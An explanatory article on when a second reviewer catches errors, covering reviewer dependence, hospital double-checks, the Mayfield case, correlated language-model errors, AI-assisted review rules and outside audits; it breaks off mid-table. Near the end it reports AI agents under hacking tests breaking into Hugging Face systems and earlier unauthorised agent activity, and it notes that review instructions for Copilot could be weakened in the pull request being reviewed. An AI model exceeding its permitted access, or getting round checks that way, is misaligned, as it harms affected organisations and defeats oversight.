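| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss, if *N* is 40% | Escaped errors if each reviewer misses 40% | Escaped errors if each reviewer misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40% | 160 | 2.5 |
| Low | 43% | 172 | 4.9 |
| Moderate | 49% | 194 | 9.3 |
| High | 70% | 280 | 26 |
| Complete | 100% | 400 | 50 |

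Dependence increases missed errors by a larger proportion when the reviewers are good. Moderate dependence lets through about a fifth more errors than zero dependence if each reviewer misses 40%, but almost four times as many if each misses 5%. In the earlier budget example, the weaker colleague caught only 30% of the errors the supervisor had missed, which halved the time the second check saved. That catch rate corresponds to high dependence with *N* at 40%.

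In the table, an error counts as caught if either reviewer flags it. That rule also increases false alarms. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 1 in 15 correct drafts would together flag about 13% of them. If the company acts only when both reviewers flag a draft, false alarms almost disappear, but two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch only 36%.

The percentages behind the formulas are little more than guesses. Yang and Park write that they have no documented technical basis, and that the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available. Engineers have still used them unchanged for more than four decades.

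Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of *a* from the mistakes of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each is based on only one or two students who failed at both actions, and the same student carried out both actions in a pair. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often a colleague repeats a manager's mistakes.

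A company could use their method to measure dependence between its own reviewers. Suppose it plants errors in a batch of budgets, and the first reviewer misses *w* of them. If the second reviewer also misses *m* of those, then

*a* = (*m* − *wN*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *N*)].

If the manager misses 40 of 100 planted errors and a colleague misses 28 of those 40, *a* is (28 − 16) ÷ 24, or 50%. The company would also have to measure *N* by giving the colleague other drafts with planted errors to review alone. With only 40 missed errors, the estimate would be rough, but it would probably be more useful than a value from a nuclear handbook.

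### Why reviewers miss the same errors

A newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers how a first failure changes the context in which people act next. When a manager passes a faulty budget to a colleague, the most obvious change is that the colleague may learn the manager's verdict. A colleague who hears that the budget "looks fine" has a reason to want more evidence before flagging a problem. If the manager points out a doubtful travel figure, the colleague may check that figure closely and skim the rest.

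Reviewers with the same training can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed 18% of the digit errors but 69% of those that required knowledge of the accounting rules. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of both kinds, so each reviewer misses 43.5% on average. If the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, about 19% of errors would escape. But if each kind of error is equally hard for both reviewers, the share is

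(0.18² + 0.69²) ÷ 2,

or about 25%. That corresponds to an *a* of 26%, between moderate and high dependence. A colleague who knows the accounting rules would catch many more of the remaining errors than another generalist, even if the two have the same catch rate on an average batch.

Two reviewers who rely on the same evidence can miss the same errors. If a manager and a colleague both compare the travel budget with last year's spreadsheet, neither will notice that the spreadsheet is wrong. Reviewers who start from different records, such as the contract with the travel agency and the unit's staffing plan, are more likely to catch what the other missed.

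Each reviewer may also check less because there is another one. The first may leave verification to colleagues, as one worker in Lee and colleagues' survey did, and the second may assume that the first has done the main check. If this cut each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 37%, two independent reviewers would together catch about 60% of errors, the same share as one reviewer working alone at the original rate. The handbook's formulas do not include this loss, because the loss raises *N* itself.

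### Double-checking medicines in a hospital

For decades, children's hospitals around the world have required two nurses to check many medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) studied this practice on nine wards of a paediatric hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer then identified errors by comparing the observations with the patients' medical records, without knowing how the nurses had checked the doses.

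Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked only 36 of these (1%) independently. For 92.5% they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete double-check or none.

Where policy required double-checking, the study found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The study also included far too few independent checks to show whether those worked better.

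Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, so the mandatory ones nurses completed during the study took about 355 hours in total. That is a lot of nursing time for a benefit too small or uncertain to detect.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may have paid more attention to a check they had decided to make. But the double-checks were not assigned at random, and the nurses who chose to make them may have been more careful anyway. If nurses mostly double-checked the riskier doses, the true benefit could be larger than 29%.

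A systematic review summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* also found insufficient evidence that double-checking in hospitals leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether the nurses checked independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons nurses do not follow the procedure. It also warns that a recorded double-check does not mean that two people thought about the dose separately.

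A finance department could easily end up in the same position, because a second signature does not show whether the colleague traced the travel figure or only confirmed what they were told.

### The Mayfield fingerprint error

After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from evidence connected with the attack. An FBI examiner ran a computer search of a national database for one of them, and the list of candidates included a print from Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. The examiner declared a match, and two FBI colleagues confirmed it. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. A court-appointed expert also agreed with the match.

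All four examiners were wrong. The US Department of Justice inspector general's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports that Spanish police told the FBI on 19 May that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, after 14 days, and the FBI apologised to him and his family.

The prints were unusually similar. The first examiner marked 15 features as common to the Madrid print and Mayfield's finger, and other examiners later used 10 of them to identify Daoud. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no published example of two different fingers with so many corresponding features in sequence.

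The computer search made such a coincidence much more likely. It looks for the closest prints in a huge database, so if it doesn't find the right person, it returns the prints that an examiner is most likely to mistake for a match. One member of an expert panel on the case had spent 14 years on a board that investigated false matches by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 false matches, all but one of which had started with a computer search.

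Mayfield's print also influenced how the examiners read the Madrid print. Five of the features they relied on had no match in Daoud's fingerprints, and all five were ambiguous or blurred in the Madrid print. None was among the seven features that the first examiner had entered for the search before he saw Mayfield's print. That examiner told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he did not know whose print it was when he declared the match, so the bias at that stage came from Mayfield's print rather than from information about him.

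Investigators disagreed about how much the verification procedure was to blame. The expert panel, which the FBI convened soon after the error, concluded that knowing the first examiner's verdict had "tainted" the two later examinations. The inspector general, who had more time and evidence, did not find enough to conclude that the verifiers' lack of independence had caused this error, but warned that it could contribute to others.

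This case isn't enough to settle the question, because nobody tested what an examiner would have concluded without knowing the FBI's verdict. The court's expert wrote that his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" after he found eight matching features, so he knew what the FBI had decided. An examiner who did not know might still have mistaken the prints for a match because they were similar.

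The Spanish police, as second reviewer, had caught the FBI's mistake and reported a negative result on 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest. The FBI did not change its mind, and the inspector general counts its failure to re-examine the print after that report among the main causes of the error.

### What blind review can and cannot fix

In a blind second review, the second reviewer does not know what the first one concluded. The panel in the Mayfield case recommended this for fingerprints. For a budget, it would mean sending the colleague a copy without the manager's comments or approval.

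Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second prevents it from influencing them, but reviewers who share the same training and evidence will still tend to miss the same errors. In the fingerprint case, it would also have helped if the verifier had recorded what they could see in the Madrid print before seeing Mayfield's. Similarly, a supervisor checking a budget can ask a colleague to estimate the unit's travel costs from its plans before showing them the AI's figure.

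Blind review takes longer because the colleague does not get pointers like those that saved so much time in the SNAP simulation. A company can get some of the benefits of both approaches by asking the colleague to record their own findings before seeing the manager's. If the colleague then changes an answer, the company has a record of both versions.

For routine work, a blind second review of a random sample may be enough. It would show whether the second reviewer finds errors that the first one missed, and so whether a second review of the rest is likely to be worth the time. The sample would have to be large enough to contain several errors.

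### When people get a second opinion on an AI's answer

Even an independent second opinion does not help if the recipient can't tell which opinion is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments with online workers. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with suggestions from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw the judgement of another worker, who had read the same review without seeing the AI's answer.

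In the experiment with 428 participants, those who always got a second opinion followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. When the second opinions came from the workers who agreed most with the AI, participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers and rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

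If the two effects stayed the same size, second opinions of this quality would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about a third of cases. Lu and colleagues also suggest that second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy as the AI gets better. If a tool gets 5% of budgets wrong, most of an unreliable second reviewer's objections would be to correct budgets.

The second opinions in this experiment were poor. To vary the amount of disagreement, the researchers chose workers by how often they agreed with the AI. Those who agreed with it most judged roughly 72% of the reviews correctly, slightly less than the AI. Those who agreed least judged only 42% correctly, which is worse than chance. A qualified colleague would presumably give better advice.

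Even the best of these workers made many of the same mistakes as the AI, although they hadn't seen its answers. They were wrong about 18% of the reviews that the AI got right, but about 60% of those it got wrong. Part of this overlap comes from choosing workers who agreed with the AI, but some reviews were probably also hard for both.

Participants had little chance to work out who was right. The median time for the whole experiment was 176 seconds, less than nine seconds for each review of almost 300 words. Most people probably did not read the reviews in full, and they probably took disagreement as a sign that the AI was unreliable. Lu and colleagues also suspect that people used the second opinion as a shortcut. A manager who opens the source documents when two reviewers disagree could get much more out of a second opinion.

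In another experiment, with 516 participants, the researchers told some people that the second opinion came from a different AI model. The opinions were the same as before, and the label did not significantly change how people used them. Second opinions significantly reduced accuracy in two of the four groups that received them.

A final experiment, with 336 participants, let people choose when to ask for a second opinion. Only about a third of those who could ask ever did. They asked for slightly more opinions when the AI was wrong. For example, people who asked workers who usually agreed with the AI did so on 51% of the reviews it got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Across both groups, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086), so there is only weak evidence that people knew when they needed help.

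The results were more encouraging for the 31 people who asked these workers for an opinion at least once. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% among similar participants who had no option to ask, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

This comparison was exploratory, and people who ask for help may differ from others in ways that the matching did not capture. In the analysis of everyone who could ask for help, having that option made people reject more of the AI's correct answers without significantly reducing how often they accepted wrong ones. The study gives managers some reason to ask selectively, but it does not show that they can pick the right drafts to ask about.

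### Do AI models share each other's mistakes?

A second AI model reviewing a draft may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Their errors were correlated, substantially more so when the models came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. The correlation was also higher between more accurate models, even though the measure ignores questions that both models answered correctly.

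This measure matters for supervisors who compare two models' answers. Suppose two models each calculate the same 1,000 budget figures. The first gets 100 wrong, and the second also gets 40 of those wrong. Comparing the answers will expose 90 of the first model's errors if the models give the same wrong figure in 10 of these 40 cases, but only 70 if they do so in 30. Those 30 shared errors will look independently confirmed.

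Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often two models would make the same mistake in a budget. When a question has four possible answers, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time. Two random mistakes in a travel budget will almost never produce the same number, but two models that both take the figure from last year's column will.

Some of the correlation between models' errors may come from the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so accurate models may be more likely to choose them. Even so, when two models agree on a plausible wrong answer, the supervisor has no more warning of the error than if both models had learned it from the same data.

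Choosing a model from another developer should therefore reduce dependence, but probably won't eliminate it. If accurate models continue to become more alike in their errors, companies may also find it harder to get useful disagreement by buying a better second model. Giving the reviewer access to the original records may help more. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that looked up every figure caught all the errors a researcher had planted. Because the errors were planted, the result does not show how well one model finds another's natural mistakes.

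### A trial in which AI-guided review worked

In breast cancer screening, AI has helped radiologists find more cancers without increasing false alarms. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening.

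In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The ASCO Post reports that the software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

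The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

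Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a significant difference. The false alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and about 5.0 without it.

Most of the improvement in the catch rate comes from these additional cancers rather than from the fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had the standard group's rate of interval cancers, its catch rate would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found only at a later screening, or might never have caused symptoms. Finding a dangerous cancer earlier can be valuable, but a higher catch rate alone does not show how many women benefited.

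The trial is still much stronger evidence for using AI in a review process than the laboratory experiments with film reviews. Radiologists were doing their normal work, and the researchers followed the women long enough to learn about many of the cancers that screening had missed. A finance department rarely has such a complete record of the errors its reviewers missed.

The AI did more than replace a second radiologist. It directed the second reading to the women at highest risk and highlighted areas for radiologists to examine. It was trained on a large collection of mammograms, which may have helped it detect signs that radiologists tend to overlook. The trial tested the risk scores and the highlighting together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

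A company could copy MASAI's allocation by sending only its riskiest budgets to two reviewers. That would work only if its risk scores identified faulty budgets reliably. MASAI used software that developers had trained, validated and tested on more than 200,000 scans, and few companies have anything like that many budgets with known errors.

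## When do company rules and laws require a second check?

Companies and laws usually require a second check when an error could do great damage, when the author is junior, when AI produced the work or when the work gets a high risk score. Some companies also pick work at random for a second check. These triggers replace the supervisor's judgement, which helps if supervisors are overconfident or reluctant to ask for a check. But each trigger misses some errors, and a rule can't ensure that the second reviewer reads carefully.

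### What each trigger misses

High stakes are a good reason for another check. In Lijo's model, even a tool that gets only one draft in a thousand wrong needs checking if an undetected error takes 6,000 minutes to sort out. But stakes are hard to write into a rule, because the rule has to be based on something measurable, usually an amount of money. If a company requires a second reviewer only for budgets above £100,000, and its AI tool uses a wrong hotel rate that adds £5,000 to each of 200 smaller budgets, the company overbudgets by £1 million without a second reviewer seeing any of those budgets.

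A rule that requires a second check only for junior staff's work assumes that they make more mistakes or are worse at noticing them. That is often reasonable, but it leaves senior people's work unchecked. In experiments by See and colleagues, feeling powerful made people more confident without making them more accurate. A senior manager may also know little about the subject of a particular document.

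A rule that applies only to AI-generated work depends on people admitting they used AI. Many workers already hide it, and an extra review gives them another reason to. Banning AI doesn't solve this. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer for Patent Owner Suing Valve Apologizes for AI Errors* (2025) describes a firm with "a solid policy of zero use of AI", where a young contract attorney used it anyway and scrambled the citations in a patent case.

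A special rule for AI also makes sense only if its work is worse than people's. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* cites a finding by the security company Veracode that 45% of AI-generated code contains security vulnerabilities, but this supports a special rule only if code written by people has them less often.

Some AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, and a company can require a second reviewer to check the low-scoring ones. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 budgets, 100 of them faulty, and gives 200 drafts a low score. If 60 of the faulty drafts are among those 200, a reviewer who catches 60% of faulty drafts will find 36. The other 40 faulty drafts are among the 800 high-scoring ones, which the rule doesn't send for review. The error rate in that group is 5%, far above Lijo's threshold of 0.85%.

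The same reviewer would find fewer errors in 200 drafts picked at random, catching 12 of about 20 faulty ones. But a random sample includes drafts that nobody had any reason to suspect, and staff cannot avoid it by hiding their use of AI or splitting a budget in two. A company could combine the two methods by reviewing all the low-scoring drafts and a random 100 of the rest. Those 100 would contain about five faulty drafts, enough to show the company that a high score does not mean a draft is safe.

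### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported figures for two of them. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times during an outage that led to about 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours, which led to another 6.3 million lost orders.

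Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times saw an email about the meeting from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes. The requirement therefore depended on both the engineer's seniority and the use of AI.

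Such a rule could easily overload the reviewers. Suppose one senior engineer supports eight others who each make five AI-assisted changes a day. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, that is ten hours of reviewing a day, and the senior engineer would have to skim.

Amazon denies that it introduced the rule. A spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. In a public statement, Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless said the cause was unrelated to AI, and blamed its systems for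 letting the engineer's mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

The reports and Amazon's denial are hard to reconcile on how much AI contributed. Roytburg recounts a Financial Times report that an early version of a document for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. They may have been removing an embarrassing cause or correcting a mistake. Amazon has an interest in playing down the risks of tools it wants its engineers to use, but it also says the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

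Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including those for orders and payments, according to press reports based on internal documents. Canadian Occupational Safety reports that engineers working on these systems must get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. In its public statement, Amazon did not mention the reset and confirmed only that it had dealt with the problem and updated its internal guidance.

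The reset is consistent with Amazon's denial because it applies to important systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the change. Basing the requirement on the system's importance also suits the incident Amazon described better than the rule it denied. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered the incident, since the AI only gave advice, and a rule for all AI-assisted work would have covered it only if the engineer had mentioned that advice.

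Even then, the second engineer would have had to notice that the wiki was out of date. If both engineers had missed it, only a technical limit on how far one mistake can spread would have contained the damage, and by Amazon's own account, its systems lacked such a limit.

Amazon has confirmed a second-check rule in a separate case at its cloud division, AWS. After an outage of its Cost Explorer service, it announced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

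### GitHub lets an AI approve code

On GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, a company can require one or more approvals before a proposed change, called a "pull request", becomes part of the code. In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that its AI reviewer, Copilot, can now give one of the required approvals.

The option is off by default and still in public preview. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation within it or a single code repository, and can choose which files Copilot may approve. If anyone adds to the change after Copilot has approved it, the approval no longer counts and someone has to request a new review. When the option is off, Copilot still assesses in its reviews whether the change is ready, but that assessment does not count towards the required approvals.

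Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests that a team could let Copilot approve documentation and test files while people keep control of code for logins and payments. This trigger is also based on stakes, and uses a file's location as a rough guide to how much harm it could do. But documentation can cause serious harm too, as in the incident Amazon described, where the bad advice came from an outdated wiki.

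The main attraction is speed. According to GitHub, a review usually takes less than 30 seconds, so nobody has to wait for a colleague. Companies can also choose between a cheaper review that looks for glaring problems and a deeper one for complex or security-sensitive code.

According to GitHub's documentation, companies can write instructions for Copilot's reviews in files stored with the code. Copilot reads these files with any proposed changes included, so that programmers can test new instructions before adopting them. In principle, a programmer could therefore weaken the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. A company that turns on AI approvals should exclude the instruction files from what Copilot may approve, so that a person has to look at any change to them.

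When someone asks Copilot, GitHub's AI coding tool, to create a pull request, GitHub does not count that person's approval towards the required number, and someone else must approve it. The rule treats the person who gave the instructions like an author, who should not be the only one to check the work.

In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could fully review changes written by its own coding agent. The September announcement does not specify whether Copilot may also approve them. If it may, the author and the second reviewer could be much the same AI, and language models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A company can avoid this by requiring a person to approve everything the agent writes.

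Smith also notes that Copilot does not get fired or carry the same accountability as a human reviewer when something breaks. If Copilot gives the only required approval, the company still has to decide which person is responsible for the change.

### Second reviews in financial auditing

Auditors of company accounts have worked under detailed rules on second checks for much longer. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standards, which many countries use, require an audit firm to arrange an independent quality review for every audit of a company listed on a stock exchange. The firm must also arrange one when the law requires it or when the firm decides that an audit's risks justify it. The main trigger is therefore how much is at stake in the audit.

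ISQM 2, the standard for engagement quality reviews, does not allow a member of the audit team to act as the reviewer. A partner who used to lead the audit must wait at least two years before reviewing it. The reviewer discusses the most significant judgements with the team and reads selected documents behind them. Under another standard, ISA 220, the lead partner may not date the audit report until the review is complete, so the reviewer can delay the report's release.

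ISA 220 also requires the team to consult someone, inside or outside the firm, about difficult or contentious matters. The lead partner must make sure that the adviser agrees with the team's record of the conclusions and that the team has acted on them. This makes it harder for the team to misread the advice or to consult someone only for the record. However, unless the firm's policies list the matters that need consultation, the partner has to recognise them, and an overconfident partner may fail to do so.

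The quality review has limits too. The reviewer does not have to gather evidence for the audit opinion, and the lead partner remains responsible for the audit. The review can miss an error in a document that nobody thought significant. A finance department that copied this system for AI-drafted budgets would not release a budget until a colleague who had no part in preparing it had examined the main assumptions, such as staff numbers. The department would still need someone to check the individual figures.

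### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second check for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a database to find out who someone is. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

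The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply in these areas where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

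The protection this rule gives will depend on what "separately" means in practice. Three FBI examiners agreed that the Madrid fingerprint was Brandon Mayfield's, so a two-person requirement alone would not have prevented his arrest. Article 14(5) does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a match even if the second person never compared the faces.

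### A citation check that missed invented cases

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell submitted to a New York bankruptcy court an emergency motion containing AI-generated errors. Partner Andrew Dietderich apologised in a letter to the judge dated 18 April and explained which safeguards had failed (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026).

The firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI. The training teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every citation that an AI provides. Dietderich admitted that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the firm's AI policies. The firm's general process for reviewing legal citations should have caught what they missed, but it "did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI" or other errors that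 seemed to be at least partly human.

PYMNTS calls this an internal secondary review process. The letter shows that a required review failed, but Dietderich did not say who carried it out, so we can't tell whether two people independently read the same citations and missed the same errors.

Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out some of the errors in a public filing, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). They had a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the motion, which an internal reviewer may not have. The letter corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion. When the firm that filed the motion checked its other filings in the case, it found more mistakes that it did not believe came from AI, which suggests that its review was also missing ordinary errors.

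More rounds of review do not necessarily help. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a lawyer's explanation of how a memorandum on maritime law came to include unverified AI-generated quotations. The lead lawyer had used AI to write an outline, then confirmed in a legal database that the cases were real and relevant. The memorandum went through more than eleven rounds of revisions in a week, but nobody compared the quotations with the court opinions. Later readers may have assumed that the first check covered the quotations too.

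Courts have responded by stressing that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it. White & Case (2026) report that many courts now require lawyers to certify how they have dealt with AI-generated content. The American Bar Association's ethics committee has also concluded that lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before giving it to a court. In Canada, the Alberta Court of Appeal held a lawyer responsible for invented citations in a document a contractor had drafted, as Wilbur (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

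These rules give lawyers more reason to check, but a lawyer who has checked nothing can still sign a certificate. A firm could instead require the author to attach the relevant page of every case cited, with the quoted words marked. An invented case would have no page to attach, and a second reviewer could compare each quotation with its source in seconds. A finance department could similarly ask for the contract or staffing plan supporting each large figure in a budget.

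## When do organisations bring in outsiders, and what do outsiders find?

Organisations bring in outsiders when they want someone else to vouch for their work, when a failure has damaged trust in it, or when the law requires an outside check. Outsiders can find errors that everyone inside has missed, but only in the material they get to see. Their reports are more reliable when the organisation under review does not choose and pay the reviewers.

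### What an outsider adds and lacks

In 2025, Deloitte Australia apologised for a report in which an outside reader had found errors. The report assessed an automated system for penalising jobseekers, and the government had already published it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his university. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the government published a corrected version.

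Rudge knew the literature better than whoever had reviewed the report, and he had nothing to lose by finding a mistake, whereas an employee who finds one may hold up colleagues' work or embarrass a boss. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, invites outsiders to test its AI models partly because they may know things its own staff don't. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits.

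Rudge could also read the whole report and look up every reference. Most outsiders depend on the organisation for files and may not know which files exist or what the staff's shorthand means. The organisation may also decide which questions they can investigate.

The formula for dependence between reviewers gives a rough idea of how much access an outsider needs. A colleague who normally misses a share *N* of errors, and whose dependence on the supervisor is *a*, will find

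(1 − *a*)(1 − *N*)

of the errors that the supervisor missed. Suppose that an outsider is just as skilled and completely independent of the supervisor, but sees only a share *s* of the work. The outsider will find

*s*(1 − *N*)

of those errors, which is more than the colleague finds only if *s* is greater than 1 − *a*.

When dependence is high (*a* = 50%), the outsider has to see more than half of the work to be more useful than the colleague. In the earlier example of 1,000 budgets, the supervisor missed 40 errors. If *N* is 40%, the colleague will find 12 of them, while an outsider who sees 30% of the budgets will find about 7. This assumes that the errors are spread evenly. If the company chooses which budgets to show, the outsider may find none.

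### Reviews that a company invites

A company that volunteers for a review can choose the reviewer and negotiate the terms. It may want the review mainly so it can say that somebody independent has looked, much like a manager who collects signatures for protection. But an invited reviewer can still reach an unwelcome conclusion.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of AI systems automating AI research in a risk report that the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its model was being used, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and noted that METR's own earlier research had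 shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

An internal reviewer could have checked every number in the survey and still missed this problem, because it lay in what Anthropic inferred from them. Anthropic continued to accept such reviews. METR lists two more reviews of sections of the company's August risk report, published in October and November 2026.

Some invited reviews leave the company more control over what the public learns. METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR (2026) disclosed these terms at the top of that account. This helps readers judge the result, but they can't know whether METR would have written something different without the approval requirement.

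### Two organisations that limited outside scrutiny

The UK Post Office invited an outside review and then restricted it. Its accounting software, Horizon, showed cash shortfalls at many branches, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the subpostmasters who ran them. In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament, it hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine the software. In an interim report in 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but also described defects that had affected dozens of branches.

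Second Sight then began to investigate individual subpostmasters' complaints for a mediation scheme. It asked for the Post Office's legal files on the prosecutions, but the Post Office withheld many of them. In March 2015, shortly before Second Sight completed its final general report, the Post Office announced that it was ending the firm's contract. It also disputed the report's findings. Second Sight's lead investigators, Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in 2024 that the Post Office had obstructed their work.

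In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Second Sight, an outside firm, had raised serious doubts years earlier, but like any outsider that depends on its client for both files and its contract, it could not make the Post Office investigate.

Australian officials avoided getting a definite answer from outside lawyers about the scheme known as Robodebt, in which the government compared welfare payments with tax records and calculated what people supposedly owed. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. A clerk who checked only the arithmetic on one of these debts would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the method.

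The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method was not consistent with the law. The government went ahead anyway. In 2018 the department asked a private law firm, Clayton Utz, which said in draft advice that the law did not support the method. The department left the advice in draft and the scheme continued. The government did not get an opinion on the method from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, until 2019.

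Both organisations had outside experts but didn't act on the experts' findings. To prevent this, a company could agree a completion date in advance and have the final report sent to somebody who does not run the system under review, such as the board's audit committee. The manager responsible for the system could still dispute the findings but could not leave the report unfinished.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach first?

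In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when an AI system it uses to sort security alerts flagged it, and disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysts used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But they still didn't know which AI model had been used or who was responsible.

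OpenAI had received several warnings by then, according to its technical report. This table shows when each company noticed something and how it responded.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised activity by an agent | Its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
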